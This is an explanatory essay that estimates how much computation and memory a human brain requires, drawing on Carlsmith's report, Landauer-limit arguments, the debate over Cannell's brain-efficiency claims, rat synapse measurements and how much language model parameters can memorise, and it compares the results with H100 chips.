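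There are several reasons to think this figure is too high. The network may be a very wasteful way to predict a neuron's behavior. It ran about 2,000 times as fast as the detailed simulation it imitated, so one change of method had already removed most of the computing time, and Beniaguev and colleagues thought a much smaller network might work as well. The network also predicted the exact timing of spikes, while in many parts of the brain only the average firing rate may matter. Finally, most neurons are not large cortical cells. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* puts about 20 billion of the brain's roughly 80 billion neurons in the neocortex. If only those needed such a network, the total would fall to 4 × 10^20.

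Other studies of dendrites used much simpler models. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to predict the responses of a detailed model neuron and explained 94% of their variance, compared with 82% for a single layer. In 2018, Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage of another detailed model with more than 90% accuracy by adding the inputs and applying one nonlinear function to the sum. These results are hard to compare with those of the seven-layer network because the neurons, inputs and standards of accuracy differ, but they show that a model can include what dendrites do without requiring millions of FLOP per millisecond.

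Carlsmith credits Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, with a more general argument that dendrites add little to the computation required. Dendrites branch like a tree, so each input enters at one place and the branches can combine signals only on the way to the cell body. Suppose that adding a neuron's 1,000 inputs takes one FLOP each and determining whether it fires takes another 10, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead split among ten branches, each of which processes its share before passing on a result, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Even with as many branches as inputs, it would increase about elevenfold.

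The saving is less certain if the program computes only when spikes arrive. A neuron with 1,000 inputs, each active once a second, receives on average one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. If 100 branches each need a 10-FLOP calculation every millisecond even when no spikes arrive, the neuron needs 1,000 times as many FLOPs. So under the tree argument, dendrites add little computation only if the program can skip quiet branches or needs few branches. Branches may seldom be quiet, since in one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced their own spikes five to ten times as often as the cell body did.

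Beniaguev and colleagues proposed training a single real neuron to recognise handwritten digits, which would tell us more than any of this evidence. Success would strongly suggest that neurons have abilities that the simple count misses, but Paul Christiano, another adviser on the project, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. Carlsmith points out that needing a large computer to predict something does not mean that the thing can do what the computer can. Forecasters use supercomputers to predict hurricanes, for example, but nobody could use a hurricane to run a supercomputer's programs. The seven-layer network is a good reason to take estimates near 10^21 seriously, but not to move the central estimate anywhere near that number.

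### Checks from vision and communication

Moravec took a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do and scaled up from it, which Carlsmith calls the functional method. Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement, which is all Moravec assumed it did. It also anticipates where moving objects will be, adapts to different lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. Estimates based on deep networks that predict the retina's output in more detail suggest 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The whole brain is a thousand to a million times the retina, depending on whether they are compared by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. Scaling up therefore gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations a second from Moravec's figure and 10^16 to 10^20 from the deep network estimates.

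For the visual cortex, Carlsmith used EfficientNet-B2, a compact network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It takes about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so the network needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up with them. To scale this up, he had to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computation the network would need to perform as well as a person.

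| Share of visual cortex that does comparable work | Extra computation to match people | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| 1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| 1% of the primary visual cortex only | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith calls both guesses "very made-up", and they cause most of the spread. The highest result is 30,000 times the lowest, and the guesses account for all but a factor of ten of that. The agreement with the mechanistic range therefore shows only that guesses that don't look absurd can produce results in that range. Carlsmith takes the agreement as weak evidence that the range isn't much too low.

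Another approach starts from how much information the brain moves around. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* explains that communication takes time, space and wiring, and can limit a computer as much as arithmetic does. TEPS (traversed edges per second) is the number of links a machine can follow each second while searching a large network. AI Impacts counted each spike at a synapse as following one link, which gave the brain 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS. The supercomputers it examined performed roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS, so a brain with the same ratio would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

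This estimate is not fully independent of the mechanistic method. Both start with spikes at synapses, and they differ only in whether they count each spike as 1 to 100 FLOP or more than 500. The higher number reflects the balance engineers choose between computation and communication in supercomputers. Levy and Calvert's finding that the cortex spends 35 times as much energy on communication as on computation suggests that the brain is balanced quite differently. Christiano reached a much lower figure with a rougher comparison. He judged that the brain's capacity to move information was no better than that of Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

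### A ceiling from the physics of heat

The Landauer limit makes it possible to put a number on the brain without knowing how neurons work. The least heat released by erasing a bit is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature, 310 kelvin for a living brain. This is 3 × 10^-21 joules. An organ that uses 20 watts can therefore erase at most

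20 joules per second ÷ (3 × 10^-21 joules per bit) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Sandberg's 2016 paper, which Carlsmith quotes, gives 1.6 × 10^22, more than twice as many, because it uses 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Taking the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm gives that value.

Converting bit erasures into FLOP requires an assumption about how many bits each FLOP erases. If each FLOP erases one bit, an ideal computer with the brain's power supply could do 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If each erases eight bits, it could do about 10^21 FLOP/s. With the multiplier circuits in today's chips, which discard many intermediate results, it could do about 10^19 FLOP/s.

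These numbers are upper bounds, not estimates of what the brain does. They assume that all the energy goes into erasing bits, with the least possible energy per bit, whereas neurons use most of their energy for things like pumping ions back across their membranes. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near the limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In notes on a conversation with the physicist Jared Kaplan, Open Philanthropy compares the method to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election.

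The figure of 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is also not quite a ceiling on what is needed to match a brain, because the Landauer limit applies to erasing information. In theory, a reversible computer can carry out very long calculations while erasing almost nothing, by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. If neurons computed this way, copying them on an ordinary computer could take more FLOP/s than this bound. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that they do, partly because other methods give lower numbers and partly because several of the experts he consulted were confident that matching the brain takes far fewer FLOP/s than the bound.

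Kaplan still finds the bound useful for answering people who say the brain might be doing any amount of computation. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for large brain simulations, has estimated that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. That is more than 50 million times the number of bits a brain can erase in a second, so almost all of those operations would reproduce chemistry that could not be ordinary computation.

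### Is the brain close to the practical limit?

If the brain does 10^15 operations a second and each erases eight bits, the Landauer limit requires 24 microwatts. The brain uses about 800,000 times as much. Yudkowsky similarly claimed that the brain is about six orders of magnitude short of the limit. Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the limit badly understates what a working computer needs, and that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best possible for its size.

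The Landauer minimum at room temperature is about 0.02 electronvolts (one electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). Cannell first calculates that a switch operating at that energy ends up in the wrong state 49% of the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it still fails 1% of the time. He therefore allows up to one electronvolt, about 50 times the minimum, for each reliable operation.

Cannell then applies this energy per bit to wires. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and counts one bit-energy for every tile a bit crosses. A reliable signal would then need about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per bit for each millimetre, or 10 femtojoules with heavy error correction, and real wires on chips use about that much. At an average of 10 bits a second, a million kilometres of axons and dendrites would need about 1 watt.

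Synapses need additional energy because they work with varying quantities of charged particles instead of ones and zeros. Random fluctuations blur such a signal, so distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits) takes on the order of 100,000 particles. Cannell estimates that this requires 0.1 to 1 watt across all the brain's synapses. Together with the power used by the wiring, that is a substantial part of the 10 watts he assumes the brain uses.

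DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous writer, answered each step of Cannell's argument in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Representing a bit reliably does take more energy than the Landauer minimum, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and physics requires it to lose only the minimum. A computer also need not multiply with charged particles as a synapse does. DaemonicSigil puts the minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's version. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

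Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, which include brains and every chip now on sale. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" each time. He also rejected the figure of 0.32 electronvolts because it leaves out the wiring inside a multiplier.

The concession affects the upper limit on the brain's operations per second. If 6,000 electronvolts were a true minimum for each synaptic operation, 20 watts could support at most 2 × 10^16 of them a second, and every higher estimate would be wrong. With DaemonicSigil's minimum, the limit is at least 4 × 10^20. Cannell criticises Carlsmith's range as needlessly wide, and on Cannell's assumptions the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second. But if his energy figures apply only to machines that people now know how to build, evolution could have found a more efficient design.

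A prize contest that followed the exchange weakened the argument about wires in particular. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes a counterexample by a participant called spxtr, who calculated the losses in 100 metres of ordinary copper coaxial cable. With one watt of signal at 5 gigahertz, the cable could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second while losing about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. That is less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure, without superconductors or reversible logic. Byrnes, another winner, objected to treating a wire as a row of tiles. In a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises almost everywhere at once, so no energy is spent copying the bit from one nanometre to the next.

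The organiser, who had given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it but still found many of his points about design trade-offs sensible. That assessment seems right. A thick cable can't replace the wires inside a chip, where spxtr agrees that signals typically use 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Spxtr attributes this to engineering constraints. Such constraints can last for decades, or a single invention can remove them.

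Heat raises the same problem. Cannell calculated that a brain a tenth as wide, using the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin, based on the formula for an object that cools only by radiation. Commenters on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that neither brains nor chips cool that way. Blood carries heat out of the brain, and fans or liquids carry it away from chips.

#### What each view implies for better chips

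Cannell cares about the limit because it determines how much chips can improve after they match the brain. If the brain is a million times less efficient than the best practical computer, chips could become a million times more efficient after matching it. He estimates this would take perhaps two decades at current rates, and much less if AI sped up the work. If the brain is close to the limit, chips will match it only when they have almost stopped improving.

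Cannell estimates that the graphics processors of 2021 were already within a factor of 10 to 100 of their practical limits. If an H100 has that much room to improve, its efficiency could rise from 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule to somewhere between 10^13 and 10^14. A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second gets 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, which is within that range. So even on his view, chips might end up slightly more or slightly less efficient than the brain.

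He also thinks that running faster would still take much more power. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, a millionth of a chip's clock rate, and he sees this slowness as a way to save energy. By his figures, brain-like hardware that uses 10 watts at the brain's speed would use 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times. A machine could still think much faster than a person, but its power use would rise at least in proportion to its speed.

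If DaemonicSigil is right, thermodynamics leaves far more room, but that room may not be usable in practice. Superconducting wires need refrigeration, and Cannell describes reversible computing as the field of one researcher and some students. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), contemporary statistical physicists regard logically reversible computation as a non-starter.

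The dispute has little bearing on whether present hardware is enough for AGI, because someone who can't make chips more efficient can still buy more of them. When a reader made this point to Cannell in 2023, he answered that Nvidia did not yet produce a million high-end GPUs a year. His objection is now out of date, since Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by 2025 use 30 gigawatts, enough to power about 17 million H100s and their supporting equipment.

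### Operations per watt in brains and chips

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is necessary. He finds the reasons for going below his main range of 10^13 to 10^17 more persuasive than the reasons for going above it, because groups of neurons often duplicate one another's work, and because evolution had to keep the brain small, energy-efficient and possible to grow from a genome, and could never redesign it from scratch. He adds that it is easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary. Madhavan's 10^18 is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range, so it is possible but probably too high.

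Carlsmith warns that we can't tell from these numbers which actual computers would suffice. He assumes a machine with enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its arithmetic units fully busy, which real machines seldom achieve. An H100's rated speed matches his central estimate, but this doesn't show that one H100 could run an AGI.

With that caveat, the brain's efficiency can be compared with that of chips. Olin-Ammentorp counts each spike at a synapse as one operation. At 0.7 spikes a second for each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, a 20-watt brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations a second per watt. Most of the 170 accelerators in the survey he used fall below the lower figure. A few approach or exceed it, mainly those that calculate with 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers. If the trend continues, he expects that a digital multiplication could use no more energy than a synaptic operation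 within about a decade.

The H100 performs 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt at 16 bits and nearly 3 trillion at 8 bits, so halving the precision makes as much difference as several years of progress. Newer chips use even lower precision. Nvidia rates Rubin, its 2026 generation, at 5 × 10^16 operations per second per GPU for 4-bit inference. That is 50 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, but he assumed 8-bit numbers, and a chip that runs language models well at 4 bits might not run a model of neurons well at that precision.

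A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* objects to comparing synaptic operations with a chip's FLOP/s at all. A chip's FLOP/s rating is the number of sums or products it can return each second from the numbers it is given, whereas a count of synaptic operations doesn't measure completed arithmetic. By the chip's standard, a person who takes an hour to add a thousand numbers achieves about 0.3 FLOP/s, whatever their synapses are doing. The commenter exempts Carlsmith from this criticism because he asks how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain and doesn't claim that the brain performs it. The criticism applies more to Olin-Ammentorp's figures, which treat one synaptic event and one multiplication as the same amount of work.

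The table shows what Carlsmith's estimates would mean for H100s running at their full 16-bit speed.

| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | Brain's equivalent FLOP per joule | H100s needed | Power of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13, bottom of main range | 5 × 10^11 | 0.01 | 7 W |
| 10^15, central estimate | 5 × 10^13 | 1 | 700 W |
| 10^17, top of main range | 5 × 10^15 | 100 | 70 kW |
| 2 × 10^21, a seven-layer network for every neuron | 10^20 | 2 million | 1.4 GW |

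At the bottom of the main range, the H100 is nearly three times as efficient as the brain. At the top, it is about 3,600 times less efficient, but the 100 chips needed to match the brain would fit in a few racks. If the chips reached only about two-fifths of their full 16-bit speed, as Meta's did in training, each row would require about two and a half times as many chips and as much power. Even then, only the last row would use more electricity than a small data centre.

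## How much information the brain stores

Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computation assume that the machine has enough memory. The amount of memory needed is even less certain than the number of operations. Published estimates of what a brain stores run from about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, to 2.5 petabytes, 20 million times as much. Most of the gap arises because researchers count different things. Some count the states the brain's synapses could take, while others test what people remember and work out how many bits that requires.

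The mathematician John von Neumann gave an older and much larger figure of 10^20 bits. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains that this figure estimates all the nerve impulses in a lifetime, not the information the brain stores.

### Bits in one synapse

The structural method multiplies the number of synapses by the number of bits that each can hold. Most recent authors use 4.7 bits per synapse, a figure that comes from rats. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus, a region that helps to form new memories of facts and events. The block measured 6 by 6 by 5 thousandths of a millimetre and contained 449 synapses, most of them on spines, the tiny bulbs that stick out from a dendrite. Spines with larger heads have stronger synapses,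 so the researchers could use head volume as a measure of strength.

Bartol and colleagues wanted to know how precisely the brain sets that strength. Occasionally, one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same spikes and sit on the same neuron, so they should be the same size if learning were perfectly precise. Any difference in size is a measure of the imprecision. The researchers found ten usable pairs in the block and seven more in two other rats. The standard deviation of the two spine head sizes in a pair was typically 8.3% of their mean. When one axon contacted two different dendrites, the figure was 39%, no lower than for random pairs.

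The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues asked how many distinguishable sizes fit into that range if each is blurred by 8.3%. They spaced the sizes so that an ideal observer would place a spine on the correct side of a boundary 69% of the time, which makes each size about 17% larger than the one before. The number of sizes is then

N = ln 60 / ln 1.17 ≈ 26,

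and log2 26 is 4.7 bits. A stricter standard of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits. Because the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of sizes, even a large error in the count would change it little. Ten sizes would still give 3.3 bits. Until then, according to Neuroscience News, researchers had credited these synapses with only one or two bits.

Some of the same researchers later reanalysed the block in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). They sorted the spines into non-overlapping bins and found 24 sizes, give or take about five. A synapse would hold 4.59 bits if all 24 sizes were equally common, but it holds 4.1 at the frequencies they observed. The agreement with the 2015 estimate of 4.7 bits is partly luck, because two changes offset each other. They put the typical variation within a pair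 at 12%, which lowers the number of sizes, but included a wider range of sizes, 163-fold instead of 60-fold, which raises it. Putting both new values into the 2015 formula gives 23 sizes.

Ten or seventeen pairs of rat synapses are weak evidence about the whole human brain. Bartol and colleagues called for measurements in other regions and species. In *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus* (2022), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues reported that the capacity varies even within the hippocampus and changes when stimulation strengthens the synapses.

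A more serious doubt is that a cortical synapse may store only about one bit of what the animal has learned, even if anatomists can distinguish many synapse sizes. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, a study of mouse visual cortex, describes synapse size as the sum of two parts, one that is either large or small and one that varies continuously. When two synapses joined the same pair of neurons, the first part tended to match, but the second did not. The continuous part may therefore be mostly random fluctuation, in which case only the large-or-small part would store what the animal has learned.

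Using such fine gradations also takes time. Many synapses release transmitter in response to only some of the spikes that reach them. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse that responds to one spike in ten would have to average over about 1,300 spikes to set its size to within 8.3%, which would take about 22 minutes at one spike a second. A single spike isn't enough to read the stored value back to that precision either.

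### From one synapse to a whole brain

With 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits each, the sum is

10^14 × 4.7 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 5.9 × 10^13 bytes, or 59 terabytes,

and with 10^15 synapses it is 590 terabytes. This is the range that Olin-Ammentorp uses. At one bit per synapse, it would fall to between 12.5 and 125 terabytes. The older rule of thumb of one byte per synapse gives similar results. With the count of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses that AI Impacts prefers, it implies 180 to 320 terabytes, well above the 10 to 100 that the group adopted.

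All these totals assume that every synapse can take any value independently of the others. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) calculates about 50 terabytes in the same way but calls this a vast overestimate, because most combinations of synaptic strengths would not make a working brain. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that only an observer who could inspect every synapse directly would reach the limit set by counting states. A real network has to retrieve what it stored through the firing of its neurons. Neuroscientists have a well-developed theory of the information in that firing, but *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) reports that they had no equivalent for the information in the connections themselves, and begins to develop one for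 a simple type of memory network.

In another respect the totals are too low, because they count the strength of each synapse but not its location. If a neuron growing a new synapse could choose among 1,000 possible partners, the choice would store 10 bits, twice as much as the strength. A complete wiring diagram would be larger still. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 36 bits, so a list of which neuron each synapse leads to would take up between 450 terabytes and 4.5 petabytes. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) shows how the storage grows further if the list also records the position and size of each terminal. Someone describing a brain would need all this space, but the brain itself does not have to remember much of its wiring, because that part follows rules that are the same in everyone.

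The best-known figure, 2.5 petabytes, has the weakest support. It comes from the psychologist Paul Reber's answer to a reader's question in a magazine column, *What Is the Memory Capacity of the Human Brain?* (2010). Reber assumed one billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, though the brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each neuron helped to store only one memory, he wrote, the brain might have room for a few gigabytes, but because neurons combine, the capacity grows exponentially to "something closer to around 2.5 petabytes". He gave no calculation for that step. Spread over his trillion connections, 2.5 petabytes is 20,000 bits each, about 4,000 times what Bartol and colleagues measured. Spread over 10^15 synapses, it is 20 bits each. Reber also wrote that the exact capacity is hard to calculate because nobody knows how to measure the size of a memory. Asked later about the 4.7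 bits for Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, he said that capacity was not the reason people forget.

### What people can be shown to remember

In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, used memory tests to measure how much people remember, without considering synapses. He treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and measured how many bits it delivered. According to Merkle, Landauer collected experiments, his own and other people's, in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later, they answered true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which can detect even a vague memory. Often a second group took the test without having studied the material, so that he could subtract the score people would get by guessing.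 He converted the remaining score into bits and divided by the study time.

*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes how Landauer converted memory for pictures into bits. His method assumes that the brain stores each picture under a random code. If the code is short, a new picture will often share its code with an old one, and the person will wrongly think it familiar. The rate of these mistakes therefore shows how long the code must be. Landauer got 10 to 14 bits per picture, and a large experiment in 2008 gave 13.8.

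People remembered about two bits per second of study, whatever the material. At that rate, 16 waking hours a day for 70 years would add up to 2.9 × 10^9 bits, or about 370 megabytes. Landauer's own total was on the order of 10^9 bits, and Merkle thought that estimate was accurate to within a factor of ten.

Such a test measures only what the experimenter asks about. Fourteen bits are enough to recognise a picture among about 16,000, but a person who passes may remember much else about it that was not tested. Landauer also did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle. Lawrence Hunter published a critique in 1988, and Landauer conceded the main limitation in the title of his reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). He had estimated how much people have in memory, not how much they could hold.

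Zheng and Meister start from how fast people take in and act on information. A good typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles 10 bits a second. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first study it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or about 2^65, so they take in 65 bits in that time, or 12 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 18 bits a second. Most of the other activities Zheng and Meister examined fall between 5 and 50 bits a second.

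*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate counts only actions that affect the task. In typing, pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not. The rate therefore measures useful choices per second and gives little indication of how much the brain processes to make them.

Zheng and Meister use this rate to calculate the most a person could ever learn. Someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping or forgetting, would acquire 3 × 10^10 bits, just under 4 gigabytes. (They describe this as the pace of a card champion, but a champion's 18 bits a second would give 7 gigabytes.) They add at most 0.8 gigabytes for what the genome could specify, and conclude that all the information in a human brain would fit on a memory stick.

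The calculation has two weak points. One is that a character of English carries one bit only for a reader who already knows English, so the rate leaves out what a child had to learn to make the language predictable. This omission is small, since Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult's knowledge of English comes to 12.5 million bits. Nearly all of that is word meanings, at an estimated 300 bits for each of 40,000 words, while grammar takes only about 700 bits. They leave out accents, tone and conversational skill, but these would have to add a thousand times that total to matter here.

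The other weak point is that people may learn a great deal without noticing. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment on kittens raised surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted to lines within 20 degrees of vertical. Even if it adapted perfectly, it learned only that angles fell within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which is log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. Such regularities are the same all over the visual field, so the brain gains no new information by learning them again at each point.

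That is convincing for general statistics like the angles of lines, but it does not cover the look of a particular street or the feel of a tool in the hand. By Zheng and Meister's figures, one optic nerve can carry up to 100 million bits a second. If the brain permanently kept one ten-thousandth of that, it would accumulate 4 terabytes in a century, a thousand times their total. They reply that nobody has proposed a convincing way for the brain to take in so much without the person noticing. Four gigabytes is therefore a reasonable estimate of what people learn through attention, but a less certain upper limit on everything they learn.

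### Thousands of synapses for each remembered bit

Both kinds of estimate could be right. If a brain with 10^14 synapses learns at most 3 × 10^10 bits, it has at least about 3,000 synapses for every bit it learns. Landauer's figure implies 100,000 synapses per bit.

The brain could plausibly use so many synapses. Byrnes suggests that it needs many copies of the same knowledge, which would account for some of them. Zheng and Meister think that the learning rules available to living cells may use space inefficiently, or that the brain may store its memories with massive redundancy. They find little evidence that it keeps spare copies of whole neurons, so the redundancy would have to come from spreading each memory over many synapses. Spare capacity may also be useful because a brain cannot know in advance what it will need to learn.

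The relevant estimate depends on what someone wants to build. A machine that copies a brain synapse by synapse needs tens or hundreds of terabytes. A machine with different software needs room for what a person knows, whatever the genome supplies, and further learning, which might take a few gigabytes or many times that. In 1988, Merkle took Landauer's number as a sign that people could build a device with human skills using "little more hardware than we now have", if they knew how to organise it. But Landauer had measured only how much people retain, which does not establish that the computers of 1988 were fast enough to use that much information.

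### Memory outside the synapses

Some biologists doubt that synapses store lasting memories. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (Cook, 2026) collects the evidence, much of it from an earlier review by Samuel Gershman. Two neurons must fire within 40 to 60 milliseconds of each other to change the synapse between them, yet animals learn to connect events that are hours apart. Most spines in the hippocampus are replaced every two weeks or so, while memories can last for decades. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although metamorphosis dismantles the relevant synapses.

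None of this is decisive, because memories may move from the hippocampus to more stable parts of the brain, and stored information can outlast the material that holds it. For example, Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, proposed that a marked protein could pass its mark on to each new protein that replaces a worn-out one.

The alternatives include chemical marks on DNA, changes to the proteins that package it, and RNA. Cook speculates that the clusters of molecules that read genes, and so keep a skin cell a skin cell, also store memories in neurons. If memories were stored in the nucleus, information would have to travel there from the synapses and back out to produce the right pattern of spikes, all within the second or so it takes to remember something. Cook writes that few researchers accept these proposals because there is no known mechanism for this.

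The structural estimates could be much higher if the brain also stored information outside its synapses. If each of its 86 billion neurons could set a million chemical marks on its DNA independently, the brain would have room for another 11 petabytes, about 18 times the upper estimate for synapses. A few extra bits per neuron would barely change the total, because synapses outnumber neurons at least a thousandfold. The behavioural estimates would stay the same in either case, because a person who recalls the order of a pack of cards has stored 226 bits wherever the brain keeps them.

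### The brain and the video archive

Comparing the brain's memory with a video archive requires a rate for converting video into bytes. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* gives about 8 million bits a second for a high-quality YouTube stream, and the New York Times (2024) gives 5 million for high-definition video. At the higher rate, the storage estimates equal the following amounts of viewing time.

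| Estimate of what a brain stores | Size | Equivalent in video |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer, learned in a lifetime | 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes | 2 minutes |
| Zheng and Meister, the most one could learn in 100 years | 4 gigabytes | Just over an hour |
| 10^14 synapses at 4.7 bits | 59 terabytes | 1.9 years |
| 10^15 synapses at 4.7 bits | 590 terabytes | 19 years |
| Reber | 2.5 petabytes | 79 years |

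(Reber wrote that 2.5 petabytes would hold more than 300 years of television, which implies a much lower picture quality.)

The claim is therefore true if taken literally. Nineteen years of video is about 160,000 hours, and a large video site easily holds more than that. A million hours would take up 3.6 petabytes, more than even Reber's figure.

However, most of the bytes in a video encode pixels, and very few encode what happens in it. Uncompressed high-definition video, with 2 million pixels at 24 bits each and 30 frames a second, takes 1.5 billion bits a second. Compression reduces this to 8 million with little visible loss, mainly because each frame is nearly the same as the last. Much of what remains is detail that no viewer will remember. A lecturer who speaks at 160 words a minute produces about 48,000 bits of English in an hour, using Zheng and Meister's estimate of one bit per character.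 The compressed video of that lecture takes up 29 billion bits, about 600,000 times as much.

An archive also returns only what someone put into it. It can play a film of a chair, but it cannot recognise a chair that no one has filmed or work out whether the chair will fit through a door. A brain or a neural network stores what it has learned in a form it can compute with, and this form can be very compact. A table of every product of two ten-digit numbers would fill tens of millions of large hard disks, whereas the rule for long multiplication fits on a page, gives all the same answers and also works for eleven-digit numbers.

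The comparison shows that the number of bytes is not an obstacle, since disks are cheap. It does not show whether a machine could read the data fast enough to think with it, or what the data should be.

### Parameters beside synapses

A neural network is a better comparison for the brain than an archive because its parameters, like synapses, hold learned structure. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information each parameter can store. Memorisation is hard to distinguish from understanding, since a language model that correctly adds two numbers may have memorised the sum or learned to add. The researchers therefore trained small language models on strings of random symbols, which contain a known number of bits and have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. They then calculated how many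 bits the model had stored from how much shorter a compressed copy of the strings becomes when the compressor can use the model.

As the training data grew, the amount the models stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 bits to 32 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra bits held no memorised data. Models trained instead on ordinary text memorised until they were full and then began to learn general patterns in place of particular passages. In 2024, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had estimated about 2 bits per parameter, but they counted only factual knowledge that a model could use to answer questions.

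At 3.6 bits each, a trillion parameters would hold

10^12 × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 = 4.5 × 10^11 bytes, or 450 gigabytes.

This is a long extrapolation, since the models for which Morris and colleagues list capacities have between 80,000 and 7 million parameters.

It is tempting to set 3.6 bits per parameter beside 4.7 bits per synapse and conclude that the two are nearly equivalent. But the 4.7 counts the sizes that a synapse can have, whether or not the brain uses them to remember anything, while the 3.6 counts data that went into a model and came out again. The counterpart of 4.7 for a parameter is the 16 bits that the chip sets aside for it. Like has to go with like:

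| Measure | Human brain | Model with 10^12 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| States that the hardware can take up | 59 to 590 terabytes | 2 terabytes, at 16 bits each |
| Information learned | 125 megabytes to 4 gigabytes | Up to 450 gigabytes |

The brain is ahead by a factor of 30 to 300 on the first measure, and the model is ahead by a factor of 100 to 3,600 on the second. The second comparison is still uneven, because nobody has tested how many random strings a person can memorize before running out of capacity.

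Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also pointed out in 2023 that the largest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet knew far more than any one person. He took this as a sign that chatbots have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections than the brain does.

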